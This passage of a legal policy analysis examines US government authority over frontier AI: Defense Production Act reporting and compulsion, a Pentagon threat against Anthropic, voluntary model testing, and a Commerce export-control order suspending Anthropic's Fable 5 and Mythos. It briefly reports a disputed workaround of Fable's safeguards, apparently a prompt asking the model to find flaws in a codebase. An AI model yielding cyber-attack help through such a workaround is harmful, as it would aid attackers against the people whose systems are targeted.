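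The third premise was the most novel. BIS had normally used section 705 for one-time surveys of a particular industry, including a survey of AI in 1994, and now it wanted reports every quarter with no end date. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992, he objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners. Bullock replies that nothing in the DPA requires a survey to end. The text partly supports him, because section 705 lets the president require "the keeping of such records", which is a continuing duty. Decades of narrower use would still count against BIS in court, though a court would be unlikely to apply the major questions doctrine to a reporting duty for 15 companies.

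Commentators disagreed at the time about Biden's use of the law. Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm wrote that it "begs for legislative and judicial correction", according to FedScoop's *Chevron’s downfall highlights need for clear artificial intelligence laws*. Matt Mittlesteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told FedScoop that the provisions on industry assessments were "crystal clear". In 2021, James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had called the section 705 authority "strong" but predicted that using it on AI companies would be controversial.

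No court ruled on the question. Bullock thought only a company subject to the rule could realistically sue, and the leading developers did not object to mandatory reporting as such. Anthropic asked BIS to collect reports twice a year instead of quarterly, and OpenAI wanted the questions standardized and limited to national security. Both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, so their comments are weak evidence that the rule was lawful. Still, the government probably had the better textual argument, at least for questions about security and dangerous capabilities.

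Even a lawful rule would have given BIS only information. A company would have met its obligation by reporting an alarming test result, and section 705 gives BIS no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

### The power to compel, and the threat to Anthropic

Section 705 is in Title VII of the DPA, but the power to give companies orders is in Title I. Under Title I, the government can make a company accept a contract, and it regularly requires companies to fill defense orders before all others. It can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, officials used this allocation power to ration metals such as aluminum and copper. They have barely used it since, according to Baker, and courts have seldom had to decide how far it extends.

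On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had agreed to those limits, but in January Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, written for the legal publication Lawfare before the deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded that whether the DPA authorized the Pentagon's demand depended on exactly what it demanded.

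The law clearly entitled the government to be served before other customers, with the same product on the same terms, and nobody disputed this.

If the government wanted Claude without the contractual limits, both sides had a serious argument. The government could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, which the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president chooses seems to cover. Anthropic could argue that the limits were part of its service and that it sold nobody an unrestricted Claude. The DPA does not clearly require companies to supply products they don't make. The regulations normally let a seller reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but Commerce can direct otherwise. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power favored the government in this dispute.

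The Pentagon would have a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its built-in safeguards, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this, and compared the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests. But the FBI had relied on a general law about court orders, whereas the DPA expressly gives the president some power to compel. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question, because courts have not settled whether a developer expresses its own views in deciding how a model behaves.

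The argument about conditions could also serve a president who wanted more safeguards. LawAI considers whether the government could allocate scarce AI chips only to developers that met safety requirements, or order other developers to prioritize different work. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. To ration a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot be met otherwise without serious disruption. A chip shortage might satisfy that test, but concern that a model is dangerous would not, because it has nothing to do with scarcity.

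A threat can work even if the legal theory behind it is doubtful. The DPA carries criminal penalties, so Bullock expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and ask a court for an emergency order. Rozenshtein suggested that Hegseth might be relying on the uncertainty, since he needed only a threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior.

### Is the Act still in force?

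The DPA is in force as of December 5, 2026, but Title I and section 705 are due to expire on December 11. Congress let the law lapse in October and November 2025, then extended it to September 30, 2026. On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that extended it again, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). The draft text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the DPA's end date to December 11, and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* describes the same extension. The administration was still using the law in October, when it announced up to $150 million in DPA money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*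 (2026).

According to Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Congress had not passed another stopgap by November 30, though senators expected one lasting into February or March. The stopgap would have to include the DPA to keep these powers in force. Congress has renewed parts of the law at least 53 times since 1950, so a permanent end is unlikely, but a lapse that began in October 1990 lasted until August 1991.

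A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would renew the law for longer, to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) found no companion bill in the Senate as of August 13.

The bill would restrict Title I and strengthen the power to collect information. A president could use the Title I priorities power only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Acting on a threat like Hegseth's would then require a declared emergency, though a president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress first. The bill would add no such condition to section 705, and it would raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. Even $100,000 is trivial for a frontier developer, so the criminal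 penalties and the risk of angering a major customer would probably matter more.

### Testing by agreement

The government can avoid most of these disputes if developers agree to cooperate. After Biden's 2023 order, Commerce set up the AI Safety Institute within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration replaced the institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also at NIST.

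No statute created the institute by name, but Mittlesteadt told FedScoop that a 2020 law, the National AI Initiative Act, spelled out most of its activities. The act directed NIST to support research on measuring AI systems and to develop voluntary standards for them. That is enough authority for voluntary testing, because NIST needs permission from Congress to spend money and staff time on the work but needs no power over developers if it doesn't give them orders. *Loper Bright* hardly matters here, since a developer that doesn't like the arrangement can decline to sign instead of suing.

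In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements went further in one respect than the BIS rule, under which the government would have received the companies' own test results and answers to its questions. With access to a model, government staff can run tests that the developer didn't think of or didn't want to run.

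But NIST cannot make a developer sign an agreement, hand over a model early enough to test it properly, fix a flaw or postpone a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for publishing test results. A voluntary system also works worst for the models that most need testing, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out.

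Section 708 of the DPA can strengthen voluntary agreements by giving companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out an agreement approved by the president. LawAI suggests that rival developers could use this to share warnings about dangerous capabilities, adopt common safety standards or even agree on a pace for larger training runs. The agreement would still bind only the companies that joined it.

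CAISI's weak legal footing matters more for its survival than for its daily work. Commerce set it up on its own and can also close or redirect it, as it showed in 2025 by changing the body's name and mission. In 2024 committees in both chambers approved bills to establish the AI Safety Institute in statute, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither became law before that Congress ended. Such a law would give the body a permanent mission and make it harder to abolish, but CAISI still could not compel anyone unless Congress added that power. By July 2026 some members of Congress wanted to go further. The Congressional Research Service cites a House bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft covering security tests for frontier models.

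### The June 2026 order on voluntary access

President Trump kept to the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on June 2, 2026. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

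Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. That sharing may happen well before the public can use the model. An earlier outline would have given the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government also helps choose the trusted partners, so a participating developer gives up some control over who sees its model first.

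Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. An executive order could not have authorized one without a statute behind it. A developer could still cite the clause against an official who treated the 30-day review as compulsory, but the order creates no rights enforceable in court, and a president can amend it at any time.

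The denial also covers only that section of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal authority. That same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

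## Export controls on chips, model weights and access to models, and the case for a new statute

Export controls come closer than the DPA's reporting power to letting the government stop a release, because a company that needs a license may not supply the product without one. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS lists items that need a license to export to particular countries, and can require a license for an unlisted item that might reach a dangerous user.

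These powers depend on an export or a later transfer abroad. Under ECRA, an export includes sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS calls the second kind a deemed export and treats it as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. A release happens when someone inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology, or receives the technology in speech or writing, so walking past a locked server that holds it is not enough. If a chip designer in California emails a blueprint to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the designer has exported it to India.

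### Chips

Chips are the easiest case because shipping a physical object abroad is plainly an export. BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

Chip rentals are harder to regulate than chip sales. A Chinese company that cannot buy the chips can rent them in a data center in another country. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

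A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts renting out remote access to advanced chips without classifying the rental as an export. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a seller to get a license before shipping advanced chips to any data center that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling.

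The rule has a strong legal basis for new shipments, because BIS is still controlling the sale of a chip. It is more open to challenge when a data center operator takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips. BIS requires a license for that too, and it gave operators that already had such customers 90 days to get one. ECRA supports this requirement, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. An operator could argue that it remains the user and is only selling a service. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

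### Model weights

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls on AI models, because they are the technology itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first added model weights to its export control list in January 2025. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, controlled the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but BIS formally removed it only in November 2026. Because the Export Control Reform Act has not changed, BIS could list weights again.

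An export control on model weights would have two large gaps. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover published software and technology, so the Bureau of Industry and Security could not use them to recall weights that anyone can download. A control on weights also would not affect ordinary users of a closed model, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. It would mostly affect the developer's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

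### The order against Anthropic

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and gave it to a limited group of users. In June it publicly released Fable 5, which has the same underlying capabilities but stronger safeguards. Three days later, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company at once, without public rulemaking. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required a license before Anthropic could provide Mythos or Fable to any other country or any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

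Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the workaround gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

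In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and could be found by other public models. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic's account has more public support, but the government disclosed no evidence that would let outsiders test the government's account.

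On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, but Mythos stayed limited to approved US organizations. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It also said it would give the government early access to frontier models for testing and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

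Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Its lawyer said the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

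### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick's letter cited one section of ECRA and one of the EAR. To justify the order, Commerce would have to show that:

1. Fable and Mythos are items covered by the EAR.
2. Letting a foreign person use a model exports or releases it.
3. The cited sections allow a license requirement for every foreign person in the world.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), by the export lawyer Loveless, gives the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to control. The model did not have to be on BIS's list, because the EAR also allow controls on unlisted items.

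However, ECRA defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the letter did not name one. Commerce could treat the model as software instead, but this would weaken its case inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run.

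The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could also have used the exception for published software. That exception seems a poor fit, because Anthropic had published a way to use Fable but kept the model itself secret.

The claim that access to a model is a release of technology is the weakest part of Commerce's case. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also concluded that using software over the cloud is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. BIS had taken this position for years when Congress passed ECRA in 2018, so the position carries more weight than a view Commerce adopted for one letter.

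In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacks this power now. The bill is only modest evidence of that, since a vote by one chamber in 2026 can't establish what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018.

Commerce could reply that users can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this to its models. But the Harvard essay notes that skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from object code, and the EAR do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation would better justify limiting bulk querying than cutting off someone who asks ten questions a day.

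A more promising argument is that some of the models' answers are themselves exports of technology. If Fable gave a user in Russia instructions for using a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would have sent technology abroad. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition arguably covers such outputs. This could justify an order to block them, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including help with recipes and homework. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak for anything less than a complete ban to work, which was the fact in dispute.

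The EAR section cited in the letter lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Commerce could argue that the order had to cover every foreign person because a Russian officer can pose as a Canadian customer, but Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the section to all foreign persons regardless of country or purpose. BIS has sent many such letters about chips, but those concerned particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

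The ECRA section is broader. It lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, including by informing a company that it needs a license. But the government must first identify the technology through an interagency process that considers its development abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed this process. If it had not, the section gives the order little support.

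Overall, Commerce probably had authority to control the weights and perhaps some outputs, but not all foreign use of the models.

### Why a court might never decide

A company with the better reading of ECRA could still lose in court, because section 4821 exempts actions under the statute from the APA's notice-and-comment requirements and judicial review provisions. Commerce relied on ECRA to issue the November chip rule without taking comments first, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

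The exemption from judicial review includes section 706, on which *Loper Bright* rests. A challenger can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that the agency acted *ultra vires* (outside its powers). In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited *ultra vires* claims to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. FedEx made this argument against Commerce's practice of fining carriers for illegal exports hidden in customers' packages, and lost on appeal in 2022. Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025) found that courts usually uphold export decisions that have a national-security rationale.

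In practice, this gives Commerce at least as much room to interpret the law as *Chevron* did. A judge who thought Commerce had chosen the second-best reading of "release" would probably have to let the order stand. A company could get a fuller ruling by ignoring the order and defending itself in a criminal case, where the court would have to decide whether the law required a license. Few executives would try that, since a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

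The major questions doctrine does not come from the APA, so a challenger could also raise it. The outcome is hard to predict because of the dispute in *Learning Resources* over foreign affairs. But an order that cuts off American users' access to an American product is easier to challenge than a ban on shipping chips to China.

### Would IEEPA work better?

IEEPA, the emergency law behind the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down, is broader than ECRA in that it covers transactions involving foreigners' property. The Treasury Department has already used it to ban some cloud services to Russia. To restrict access to a model under IEEPA, the government would not have to prove that using the model exports it.

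But the government would need a suitable emergency declaration. The Harvard essay finds that a 2019 declaration on communications technology concerned imports and foreign adversaries, not exports to everyone. IEEPA's Berman Amendment also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protects Fable and its answers. An AI model is less obviously informational material than a book or film, but most of what a chatbot produces is text. Treasury's sanctions office also has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter. A narrow ban on services to Chinese or Russian military agencies might survive these objections, but IEEPA would be a weaker basis than ECRA for an order like the one in June.

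### Licensing without a licensing law

The order affected other developers too. On June 26, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch and said it changed the plan at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider release.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government's review of new models is now voluntary "in name only", because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. The administration finished its framework for these reviews in August and was still keeping it secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model,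 or hold back the competitor of a company his family had invested in.

Free-market groups raise similar objections. The R Street Institute says the order amounts to the mandatory preclearance that the president's June executive order had disclaimed, with even less process. It also notes that Commerce did not restrict GPT-5.5, although the same technique reportedly worked on it. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court after labeling it a supply-chain risk, which added to suspicions of retaliation. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks the episode strengthens the case for Congress to pass an AI framework.

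Existing powers have advantages. Commerce acted within hours, while Congress has debated frontier AI for years without passing a general law. Commerce could also keep details of a security flaw secret and relax the order as Anthropic responded. Just Security suggests that Commerce may have no other tool unless the government accepts broader safety rules. Supporters of light regulation also fear that a permanent regulator would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. The administration's AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI "in bureaucracy at this early stage".

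A new statute could also make abuse easier. The June order was vulnerable partly because nobody was sure it was lawful, and clear authority to block models would remove that weakness. Whether a statute is a good idea therefore depends heavily on the limits Congress attaches. The Atlantic Council would require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and notice to Congress within 48 hours, and would have any order expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The government could still act almost as quickly under such a law. Speed also matters less for a planned release like GPT-5.6, because there is usually time to follow a published procedure.

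*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October and The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

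| Proposal | Main powers and limits | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government could block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | Revised version; not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Advanced models would need approval before release | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; developer liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
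| Anthropic's draft | Government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk; would override some state laws | Private draft; Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to ordinary licensing because a developer would have to wait for approval. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before acting, which might be too slow if a model were already helping attackers. The SAFE AI Act could do the most to slow development, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

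Any of these would give the government clearer authority over frontier models than ECRA does. But unless Congress also limited ECRA, Commerce could still send another "is informed" letter whenever the new procedure seemed too slow or demanding. Conner therefore wants disclosure and judicial review to apply to any order restricting a model, whatever law the government uses.
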